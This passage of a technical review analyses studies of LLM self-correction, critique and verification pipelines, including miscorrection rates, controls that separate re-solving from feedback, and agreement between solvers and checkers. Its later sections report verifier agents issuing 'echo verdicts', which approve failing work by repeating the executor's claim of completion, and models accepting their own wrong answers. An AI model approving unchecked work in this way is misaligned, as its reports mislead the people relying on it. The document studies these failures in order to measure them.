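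The comparison between the pipeline and the discussion can't isolate the effect of uptake either. The two designs also differed in who saw the answer and who had to approve it, and the discussion used about 616,000 tokens per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the gap in uptake remained, but the overall ranking of the designs changed.

### What a miscorrection costs

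In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often a changed answer is wrong. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions. In some experiments, a model reviewed its own answer. In others, three copies of a model debated over five rounds. The share of changed answers that were wrong ranged from 53% to 94% across the 14 experiments.

They conclude that extra agents, rounds or reviews can't improve expected accuracy unless this share changes. That doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose a solver changes 100 wrong answers and 84 of the new answers are also wrong. The miscorrection rate is 84%, but the solver has gained 16 right answers and lost none.

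One of their own results is similar. Three copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, debated 60 AIME problems. Of the 431 changed answers, 363 (84%) were wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points, from 36.7% to 45.2%. The other 68 were right, so the changes produced a net gain as long as fewer than 68 of the 363 wrong answers had replaced right ones. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting among the three copies may explain much of the rise, since 6.7 of the 8.5 points came in the first round of debate.

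Nilayam and colleagues add to the confusion by defining detection as any change of answer, which includes changes due to randomness, fresh calculation or formatting. The definition also excludes errors that a checker flags but the solver doesn't change. By this definition, self-review in Tanveer's experiment detected 32 errors instead of 41.

A more serious problem is that they count a right answer that becomes wrong as a miscorrection. They justify this by saying that changes to right answers made up less than 2% of all changes. Their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, contradict this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers there, it changed 126 of them over three runs, and 43 of the new answers were right. All 43 must have been rescues, because each question has only one right answer. But accuracy fell by 2.0 points, or about 12 answers, so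 about 55 of the 126 changes must have broken right answers.

| GPT-4.1 reviewing itself, GPQA Diamond | Answers | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 43 | 34% |
| Right to wrong | about 55 | about 44% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | about 28 | about 22% |

Unreadable answers could account for part of the fall in accuracy, but not enough of it to bring the middle row near 2%. Broken answers caused the loss. The combined miscorrection rate of 66% does not show them, because it would have been the same if all 83 wrong replacements had been harmless.

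Miscorrections are still worth counting separately because they show how much a better repair step could add. In Tanveer's experiment, 23 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review flagged became different wrong answers. The reviewer had correctly rejected all 23 drafts, so better criticism or a stronger solver might have rescued some of them.

### Agents that check their own work

A coding agent can test its work by running it, which gives it better evidence than rereading. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which agents solve by typing commands. An agent that checks its own work has no separate draft to score, so Luo and colleagues reconstructed one:

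1. Three language models read the record of each run and identified the point at which the agent first had a complete solution.
2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and scored the result with the official tests.
3. The language models classified the agent's first check of that solution as finding an error, finding none or giving no usable result.
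4. The researchers compared these labels with the score at the end of the run.

The agents checked their complete solutions 99.5% of the time, although the basic instructions did not tell them to. On average, they detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when they reported none, it was right only 52% of the time. The 49% repair rate doesn't show how often they left a detected error alone and how often they tried to fix it and failed.

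Multiplying the share of wrong first solutions by the detection and repair rates gives the gain we would expect from the first check if it broke nothing. For some agents, the actual gain was much larger:

| Agent | First solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Gain expected from first check | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 14.5 points | 14.6 points |
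| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 14.5 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 20.9 points | 28.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 19.0 points | 29.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 19.7 points | 36.5 points |

The likely reason is that Luo and colleagues labelled only the first round of checks. An agent can miss an error at first, keep testing and fix it later. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first check accounts for only a little over half of the gain. The 61% and 49% figures therefore describe the first check well but understate what the stronger agents achieve by the end of a run.

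The stronger agents in the table also detected a smaller share of their errors, but they aren't necessarily worse at checking. They make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are probably harder to find. Detection rates are hard to compare between agents that check themselves, because each agent faces a different set of errors.

Across the ten agents, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy (*r* = 0.98). Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery matters, but a stronger model would be better at both solving and repairing anyway. Their training experiment is better evidence that agents can learn to recover. They let a smaller model produce a complete solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part. In three models, this raised the share of runs that went from wrong to right by 5.6 to 9.7 points,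 while fewer than 2% went from right to wrong. The smaller models' first solutions also improved, so not all of the gain in final accuracy came from better checking.

### When a person is the solver

The same steps apply when a person answers first and an AI system gives a second opinion. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image of an ear, saw an AI system's diagnosis and could then change their own. The system gave no written critique, but a diagnosis that differs from the clinician's works much like a flag.

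The AI disagreed with the clinician in 499 cases, and the clinician adopted its diagnosis in 395 of them. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, a net gain in accuracy of 26 percentage points.

Based on the published counts, the clinician was wrong at first in an estimated 453 to 458 of the 499 disagreements with the system, and about 84% of these diagnoses became right. The clinician was right at first in the other 41 to 46, and 13 of these diagnoses (roughly 30%) became wrong. Otology professors accepted the system's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

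Clinicians broke 46 correct diagnoses, 13 of them after the AI disagreed. In the other 33 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, and the clinician changed it anyway. The product formula for breaks would leave out these 33 cases because it counts only changes made after a flag. A study of people therefore has to record changes after agreement too.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, found something similar with written advice. They asked 162 people who reported medical training or experience to answer medical exam questions, read a language model's analysis and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. One participant abandoned a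 right answer because of a single phrase in the analysis. The models wrote the analyses in advance, so these were advice rather than critiques of the participants' answers.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses two such rates to describe how people respond to AI advice. RAIR is how often people correct an initial error when the advice is right, and RSR is how often they keep a right judgement when the advice is wrong. In the ear study, RSR was about 70%. The solver in Tanveer's self-review kept 15 of its 18 falsely flagged answers, which corresponds to an RSR of 83%.

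## Separating the effect of checking from a second attempt

Following an answer from draft to final output shows where it changed, but not whether checking caused the change. A stronger reviewer model may have rescued the answer by ignoring the draft and solving the problem itself. A solver may succeed on a second try without learning anything from the first. A new prompt can also help, for example by stating more clearly how a program should read its input. The rerun control measures only chance differences between two runs of the same pipeline, but a checked pipeline usually also uses more computation and a different prompt, and often a different model.

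### Four conditions

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. One model, the solver, writes a draft, and another, the reviewer, gives the final answer. They measured accuracy under four conditions:

| Accuracy | Who answers | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | Solver | The question |
| *x*₂ | Reviewer | The question, the solver's draft and an instruction to review it |
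| *x*₃ | Reviewer | The question |
| *x*₄ | Reviewer | The question, an empty draft and the same instruction to review it |

The empty draft has the format of a real one but no useful content. For multiple-choice questions, it is two generic sentences and an arbitrary answer letter. For programming problems, it is a function that does nothing.

The pipeline's gain is *x*₂ − *x*₁. Adding and subtracting the other two accuracies splits this gain into three parts:

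*x*₂ − *x*₁ = (*x*₃ − *x*₁) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃) + (*x*₂ − *x*₄)

The re-solving effect, *x*₃ − *x*₁, is the pipeline's gain from having the reviewer answer the question instead of the solver. The scaffold effect, *x*₄ − *x*₃, comes from the review instruction and the format of a draft. The content effect, *x*₂ − *x*₄, comes from what the solver wrote.

In one test on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the solver and GPT-5-mini was the reviewer. The four accuracies were 61.6%, 79.3%, 76.3% and 74.7%.

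| Effect | Right answers | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | 151 − 122 = 29 | +14.6 |
| Scaffold | 148 − 151 = −3 | −1.5 |
| Content | 157 − 148 = 9 | +4.5 |
| **Total** | 157 − 122 = 35 | +17.7 |

Re-solving therefore accounts for 14.6 of the 17.7 points. GPT-5-mini would have produced most of the gain without seeing the draft.

The content effect is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095). Its 95% interval, calculated with the earlier formula for paired results, is −0.2 to 9.3 points, so the draft could account for half of the gain or none of it. Reliably detecting an effect of 4.5 points would take about 430 questions.

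Ning and colleagues also published each question's results under all four conditions. The review rescued 51 answers and broke 16. GPT-5-mini also answered 38 of the 51 rescued questions correctly when it saw only the question, and another five when it saw the empty draft. It got the other eight right only when it saw the real draft, and some of those may be luck. Of the 16 questions with broken answers, GPT-5-mini also got 12 wrong when it saw only the question. In most of these cases, the problem was probably more that it couldn't solve the question than that it misjudged a good draft.

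### Weak drafts of code

The second pair of models had a wider gap in ability, with GPT-4o-mini as the solver and Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer. Both pairs also answered 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test, and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The effects, in percentage points, were:

| Questions | Total | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
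|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | +17.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | +7.5 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | +26.2 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher answering alone than revising GPT-4o-mini's drafts (89.9% versus 87.4% on GPQA). A developer could have sent the questions straight to Gemini and saved the cost of the drafts.

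On code, reviewers did significantly worse with real drafts than with empty functions. For the first pair, the gap grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer keeps too much of a weak draft's structure, such as a fragile way of reading the input, when it should start again. But GPT-5-mini still solved far more problems with a weak draft (83.9%) than with no draft (61.1%), so whether a draft appears to help or harm depends on the baseline.

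GPT-5-mini, given only the problem, failed on 214 problems that the weaker Flash-Lite had solved. When it was also given an empty function to review, it solved 202 of them. The function contained no algorithm, so GPT-5-mini must have been able to solve those problems already. The direct prompt probably led it to write programs that failed for some other reason, such as how they handled input and output. An even more generic empty function worked almost as well (86.4% against 87.0%), so the review instruction may matter more than the function. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't test the instruction without a draft. If the direct prompt caused these failures, a better one might remove much of the scaffold effect.

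### The order of comparison

The split also depends on the order of the comparisons. Ning and colleagues change the model first and then add the review instruction and empty draft. One could just as legitimately give the solver the instruction and empty draft first and then change the model. This requires the solver's accuracy with the instruction and an empty draft, which is available because Ning and colleagues repeated the experiment with the roles reversed, so the weaker model also reviewed empty drafts.

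| Questions | Re-solving, model changed first | Scaffold, model changed first | Re-solving, prompt changed first | Scaffold, prompt changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +17.2 | −4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | +10.5 | +25.9 | +25.6 | +10.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | +14.6 | +42.9 | +59.5 | −2.0 |

The order of calculation makes little difference on GPQA but changes the conclusion on code. Ning and colleagues find that the scaffold produces most of the gain on code, but calculated in the other order, it produces less than half of the gain for the first pair and none for the second. Both calculations are correct. The empty draft and the review instruction did not help GPT-4o-mini but helped Gemini 3 Flash a great deal, so most of the gain needed both the stronger model and the new prompt, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Publishing all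 the accuracies, as Ning and colleagues do, at least lets readers calculate the split both ways.

### Strong drafts and weak reviewers

With the roles reversed, so that the stronger model wrote the drafts and the weaker one reviewed them, the content effect was clearly positive on GPQA (+14.6 and +26.8 points for the two pairs) and on code (+3.2 and +25.1). On HLE, it was significant only for the second pair (+12.0).

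However, a reviewer can benefit from drafts and still return answers that are less accurate than the drafts. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone and 57.6% when it reviewed Gemini's drafts, but the drafts themselves scored 89.9%, so the review lowered accuracy by 32 points. On code, the final programs scored 5.1 and 7.9 points higher than the drafts, although the direct prompt may have lowered the drafts' scores here too.

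### Asking again until a verifier accepts

An earlier experiment used a more reliable checker. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem whose answers a program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that connected points had different colours. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

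GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem, and the external verifier stopped it as soon as an answer was right. In some versions the verifier reported only that an answer was wrong, and in others it also identified the first error. In another version, GPT-4 received the original question again each round, with no criticism and no record of its earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 of each kind.

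| | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Asked again, up to 15 times | Asked again, up to 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Simply asking again produced most of the gain that detailed criticism did. With 25 attempts, it did better than criticism on every task except Blocksworld, and the prompts stayed short because they didn't include a growing history. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback makes very little difference, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

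The verifier was still essential because it decided when to stop. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, accuracy was almost the same as with a single attempt. The results show that a correct verdict can be valuable even if its explanation adds nothing.

### When criticism beats a fresh attempt

Criticism did even worse in later experiments on small code models. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 378 short Python tasks. The model solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% with up to eight retries that showed it the failed program and its test results. With the same number of fresh attempts, it solved 74.9%, so the 12.2-point gain from retrying with feedback is not evidence that the feedback helped. Telling the model only that its program was wrong worked exactly as well as showing it the test results.

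Verma traces the loss to anchoring. Across three model sizes, a model that saw its failed program wrote an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The loss was no longer significant for the 7B model, which Verma attributes to a larger model's failed program being a better starting point.

Test results can be informative and still not be worth using. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 cases in which a small model had failed a task in all of its stored attempts, and gave the model four more tries under different conditions:

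| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and the test cases it failed | 26 |
| Nothing | 26 |

The failed test cases clearly helped a model that was shown its own bad program, but only enough to offset the harm of showing it that program.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) found the same pattern in formal mathematics, where the proof language Lean checks each proof. Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 difficult problems in four fresh attempts. When it was also shown one of its own failed proofs, it solved 18. Adding Lean's error message raised this to 40, while adding a similar message about a different problem raised it only to 27, so the content of the message mattered. Most of the recovery came from 50 problems on which the failed proof used outdated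 Lean syntax. For a second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the correct error message didn't help.

Feedback can also help when it doesn't address the error. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) allowed five retries on 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm. Fresh attempts repaired 68.3% of the failures. Instructions chosen for the type of failure, such as telling the model to grasp the object before lifting it, repaired 85.3%. But instructions chosen for a different failure repaired 86.1%, and so did one fixed set of instructions for each task. The gain over fresh attempts therefore seems to come from general advice about the task, which a developer could put in the first prompt.

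Criticism can still help more than retrying alone. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 43.9% when a model retried with its earlier attempts in view, 48.6% when it wrote its own feedback, and 60.5% with feedback from the best available teacher model. Across four sets of tasks, the best teacher raised accuracy by 9.2 to 16.6 percentage points over retrying. Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student model after seeing the results, which probably inflates these gains somewhat. A strong teacher may also have solved the problem and passed on part of the solution as a hint.

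Training seems to matter too. *OProver* (2026) describes a model trained to revise Lean proofs using error messages. With a fixed total budget, it usually did better with more rounds of revision and fewer fresh starts, up to 16 rounds. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that step-by-step revision also beat repeated single attempts for frontier models, at lower cost. Its agent could search a library of known results and manage what stayed in its context, whereas Li and Li only pasted in the failed proofs. I take these results to suggest that fresh attempts are hard to beat for small models that didn't learn to use feedback, and much easier to beat for stronger or specially trained ones.

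### What a sample of right answers can measure

Most of these retry experiments start from failures, so they can count rescues but not breaks. Reitich's audit instead started with 357 working programs and counted how many broke during revision. Extra material from Mistral raised that number from 28 to 100, an increase of 20.2 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 24.9). The revisions were otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added material.

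A sample of right answers measures the break rate efficiently, because every case counts towards it. It can't measure the rescue rate or the net effect, and a checker that never changed anything would get a perfect score on such a sample. Of the 960 programs Llama 3.2 originally wrote, 603 failed their tests, and Mistral's material might also have helped repair some of these. To offset the 72 extra breaks, it would have had to rescue 72 more of them than revision alone, raising the rescue rate by about 12 percentage points, and the audit doesn't show whether it did.

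The audit also doesn't show why the material did harm. Llama may have copied Mistral's mistakes, or the longer prompt may have led it to rewrite more of the program. Supplying material of the same length about a different task would help distinguish these explanations. Verma's results suggest that extra length alone is not enough to do harm, since adding two solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect on accuracy.

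### Choosing controls

No single control rules out every alternative to useful criticism. These four cover the main ones:

| Control | What to run | What it rules out if the checked pipeline does better |
|---|---|---|
| Direct routing | Give the stronger model only the question | The stronger model simply solved the problem |
| Equal-compute rerun | Spend the same computation on fresh attempts by the solver | Extra attempts or computation produced the gain |
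| Bare "this is wrong" message | Send the solver its draft and the verdict, without reasons | The verdict or another look at the draft was enough |
| Irrelevant critique | Send a real critique of a different answer | A longer prompt or the format of a critique was enough |

Direct routing is the method to try first if the checker is a stronger model than the solver. It takes one call per question, and it would have been enough to reject the pipeline for the second pair on GPQA.

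**An equal-compute rerun** should match the checked pipeline's tokens or cost, not just its number of calls. In Li and Li's longer experiment, Qwen's attempts averaged about 9,100 input tokens when the prompt included its recent failed proofs and their error messages, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. *DeFAb* (2026), which plans to compare revision with and without feedback, also warns that equal limits on calls don't guarantee equal computation. Mei and colleagues did not match computation when they tested Opera with a model as its own critic, so extra computation could explain that result. The rerun also needs a way to choose among its answers. If the checked pipeline uses an external test to decide when to stop, the rerun should use the same test. Otherwise a majority vote is a reasonable choice.

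**The bare message**, which says only that the answer is wrong, should be sent only for answers the checker flagged. If the developer uses the reference answers to decide when to send it, the control has more accurate verdicts than the checker and the comparison is unfair. On yes-or-no questions, this control reveals little about the effect of the critique, because knowing that one answer is wrong is enough to identify the right one. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) has the second model revise the draft without a verdict or any other feedback, which measures the effect of an extra revision by itself.

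**An irrelevant critique** can come from the same kind of task or a different one, and this choice affects what the comparison rules out. Aphale and Singh took their mismatched instructions from the same task, so the instructions still contained useful general advice. This tested whether feedback has to fit the particular failure. A critique from an unrelated task would also remove the general advice. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used blanks to test the effect of length alone. It studied pipelines whose later stages couldn't see the original problem. Showing those stages the problem often raised accuracy, but showing it with nearly all its words replaced by blanks gave no gain on any of the three models tested.

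*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that revision usually worked less well without its self-criticism stage, and concludes that the criticism does more than add tokens. But removing a stage normally removes its tokens too, so replacing the critique with an irrelevant one of the same length would be a more convincing test.

In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, the solver corrected 12 of the 27 wrong drafts that gpt-oss-20b flagged. Together, the controls would help explain those corrections. If gpt-oss-20b could solve those 12 problems itself, a developer might use it as the solver. If fresh attempts using the same amount of computation corrected about 12 drafts, they would do as well as the critiques. If the solver corrected about 12 after being told only that its answers were wrong, the reviewer could give verdicts without explanations. If critiques of other problems worked as well, the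 developer should look for the general advice in them and put it in the solver's first prompt.

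## What agreement between solver and checker shows

Grading answers requires an answer key, a set of tests or an expert's time. Comparing the answers of two pipelines requires none of these and puts a firm upper limit on how much the checker can have changed accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the answers are right.

### The disagreement bound

If the two pipelines give the same answer to a question, the success rule gives both the same mark, so that question adds nothing to the net effect. Only questions with different answers can produce a rescue or a break. With *a* for answer agreement, the share of questions on which the answers match:

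−(1 − *a*) ≤ change in accuracy ≤ 1 − *a*

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 questions through both pipelines and 80 answers differ. Before any grading, the change in accuracy must lie between −8 and +8 points. If even 8 points wouldn't justify the price of the checker, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, finding the net effect takes 80 graded questions instead of 1,000. Suppose the grading gives:

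| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Rescued | 45 |
| Broken | 20 |
| Wrong both times, with different answers | 15 |

The net effect is (45 − 20) / 1,000, or +2.5 points. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.003. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, gpt-oss-20b's reviews changed 24 of the 100 answers, so grading those 24 would have been enough to find the 12-point gain.

The bound holds only if identical answers always get identical marks. Wording can sway a grader, so the developer should compare and grade extracted answers, not whole outputs. The bound is of little use for code, because two runs rarely produce the same patch, so nearly every case would count as a disagreement.

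The 920 ungraded questions also leave most of the table empty. Baseline accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 94%, the rescue rate from 4.6% to 75%, and the break rate from 2.1% to 100%. Grading a random sample of the agreements quickly narrows these ranges. If the developer grades 100 and finds 85 right, baseline accuracy is about 80% (give or take 6 points), the rescue rate is about 23%, and the break rate is about 2.5%.

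### Same agreement, different errors

Without that sample, agreement mixes right answers with shared errors. Here are two invented pairs of systems, each of which gives matching answers to 900 of 1,000 questions:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 880 | 500 |
| Same answer, wrong | 20 | 400 |
| Only the first system right | 40 | 40 |
| Only the second system right | 40 | 40 |
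| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 20 |
| **Accuracy of each system** | **92%** | **54%** |

Suppose the second system acts as a checker that solves each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. It raises 100 flags in each pair. It catches 60 of the first system's 80 errors in pair A, but 60 of 460 in pair B. A developer without an answer key would see the same number of flags and 90% agreement in both pairs.

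Contradictions can reveal shared errors without an answer key. If the solver and checker both answer "yes" to a question and "yes" to its negation, at least one of those shared answers is wrong. Counting these contradictions gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because both systems can also be wrong without contradicting themselves.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is luck. Two checkers that each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, because both accept 81% of the answers and both reject 1%. Cohen's kappa, which *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) uses to compare seven language models, corrects for this:

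kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If those two checkers actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had accepted only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging on the benchmark MT-Bench, had a raw agreement of 84.9% but a kappa of 0.51. The raw figure leaves out ties, which may explain some of the gap.

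However, kappa would not distinguish pair A from pair B. If the questions have open-ended answers, two systems will almost never match by chance, so kappa is about 0.9 for both pairs. Kappa corrects only for the matches expected if each system kept its usual mix of answers but ignored the question. It therefore still counts agreement that comes from similar training data or the same misleading detail in a question. Two copies of a model that always answer alike have a kappa of 1, no matter how many of their answers are wrong.

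*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a gap of this kind when three language models labelled the difficulties school students had in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that handles more than two raters. Their majority label agreed with the human reference at a kappa of only 0.57, no better than the best single model (0.60), so the models' agreement with one another did not show how well they agreed with people. The human labels are also judgements, and the two human raters agreed with each other less than the models did, so the models weren't necessarily wrong in every disputed case.

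### Models that check their own medical answers

A checker that sees the solver's answer can agree with it because both make the same error or because the checker tends to accept whatever it reads. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, examined both causes in questions about medical images. They tested six open-weight models that read images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal and three medical models (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). Each model answered questions from five datasets. The same model then received the image, the question and its answer in a fresh context, and judged the answer correct, incorrect or uncertain.

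The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The odds of a verification error were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

A large value of that ratio shows that a checker accepts too many answers, but it doesn't show why, so it isn't proof that solver and checker share their errors. A verification error on a wrong answer is a false acceptance, and on a right answer it is a false rejection. A checker that accepts 90% of answers at random, without reading them, has odds of error of 9 to 1 on wrong answers and 1 to 9 on right ones, which gives a ratio of 81.

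A second experiment separates the two explanations much better. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers the six had given, without saying which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgements. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each solver's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

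Models might simply favour their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller balanced sample, they favoured their own right answers too, but the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). This gap varied widely between models, at 26 points for Gemma and close to zero for Qwen and MedGemma. On the odds scale, it was not significant for any of the six models individually. There is strong evidence that models are more lenient towards their own errors, but weaker evidence that this goes beyond a general preference for their own answers.

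Hiding the first answer didn't help much either. When the models retried 1,503 of the wrong cases without seeing it, they got 125 right and gave an answer compatible with the same error in 1,138. Much of the agreement would therefore have occurred even if the checker had never read the draft.

The earlier version, which used some older models, also compared self-verification with the average of other checkers. When another model did the checking, the share of wrong answers accepted was roughly 12 to 20 points lower across the seven types of question, but the overall rate of verification errors was only 2 to 5 points lower. The other models probably also rejected more right answers, which would offset part of the gain. Medically trained models related to two of the general models also accepted fewer wrong answers, but still accepted more than half of them on every type of question.

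### Verdicts that repeat the solver's claim

Agents that work in teams have the same problem. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents separate permissions. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor does the work, and a verifier approves or rejects it. The verifier can read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, but it can't run anything itself. A fixed script then grades the result.

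Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three models to the three roles, for 2,025 runs. The verifier returned a usable verdict in 1,083 of them. It approved 384 of the 778 submissions that failed the grader, a false-accept rate of 49.4%, and rejected only 20 of the 305 that passed.

The other 942 runs had no verdict because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. How they count makes a large difference:

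| Treatment of the missing verdicts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 384 / 778 | 49.4% |
| Count them as rejections of failing work | 384 / 1,720 | 22.3% |
| Count them as failures of the verifier | 1,346 / 2,025 | 66.5% |

The last figure also includes the 20 false rejections and divides by all runs, so it isn't a false-accept rate. The 22.3% figure is the right one if the pipeline blocks any submission without an approval, but it counts crashes as rejections by the verifier. Missing verdicts also complicate the comparison between models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest false-accept rate, at 77.0%, but it returned a usable verdict in only 199 of its 675 runs as verifier.

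In the 384 false approvals, Kim and colleagues found a recurring pattern they call echo verdicts. The executor reports that the work is complete, and the verifier repeats this claim without comparing the work with the requirements. Gemini 3 Flash did this most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often approved work without looking at the evidence. Such verdicts agree with the solver but add no information, and someone reading a log that records only "approved" can't distinguish them from real checks.

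Seeing a verdict can make judges agree much more. In a test of the grader, three models judged the same 285 runs twice, once with the grader's verdict in the prompt and once without it. Hiding the verdict reduced their agreement from 0.74 to 0.07, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. Without the verdict, Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini matched the grader 82% and 83% of the time, but the grader failed 85.6% of the runs, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched it more often.

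One remedy is to have the checker describe what success would look like before it sees the solver's work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied models that judge agents on web, desktop and robot tasks. They found that some judges detected only about half of the failures, even when the agent ran on a different model. Having the judge write the description first raised failure detection by up to 25 points.

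### Two checkers and an open problem

Disagreement between checkers is more informative than agreement in one respect, because if one calls a proof valid and another calls it invalid, one of them must be wrong. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) reports such disagreement in a system that searched for proofs on the open problem of how much erased communication a two-way binary code can survive. Three checkers, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed twelve claimed solutions, and the system required all three to approve.

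In three of the twelve cases, Gemini approved the proof and GPT rejected it. A system with Gemini as its only checker would have reported a solution in all three. Claude didn't settle these disagreements, because it returned an error or unreadable output in ten of the twelve cases. The system recorded these failures as rejections, so it could not have accepted even a correct proof in those cases.

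No expert judged the three disputed proofs, so we don't know that they were false, although the problem was still open afterwards. It's also unclear whether GPT helped because it came from another developer. Gemini had written ten of the twelve attempts, so it was mostly checking its own work, but a second check by Gemini might also have rejected some of them. Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

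### Would another model family make different mistakes?

The reason to use a checker from another model family (a group of related models, usually from one developer) is that models trained differently should make different errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept producing answers until a checker accepted one. The estimated gains were largest with a checker from another family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions were more similar to their own.

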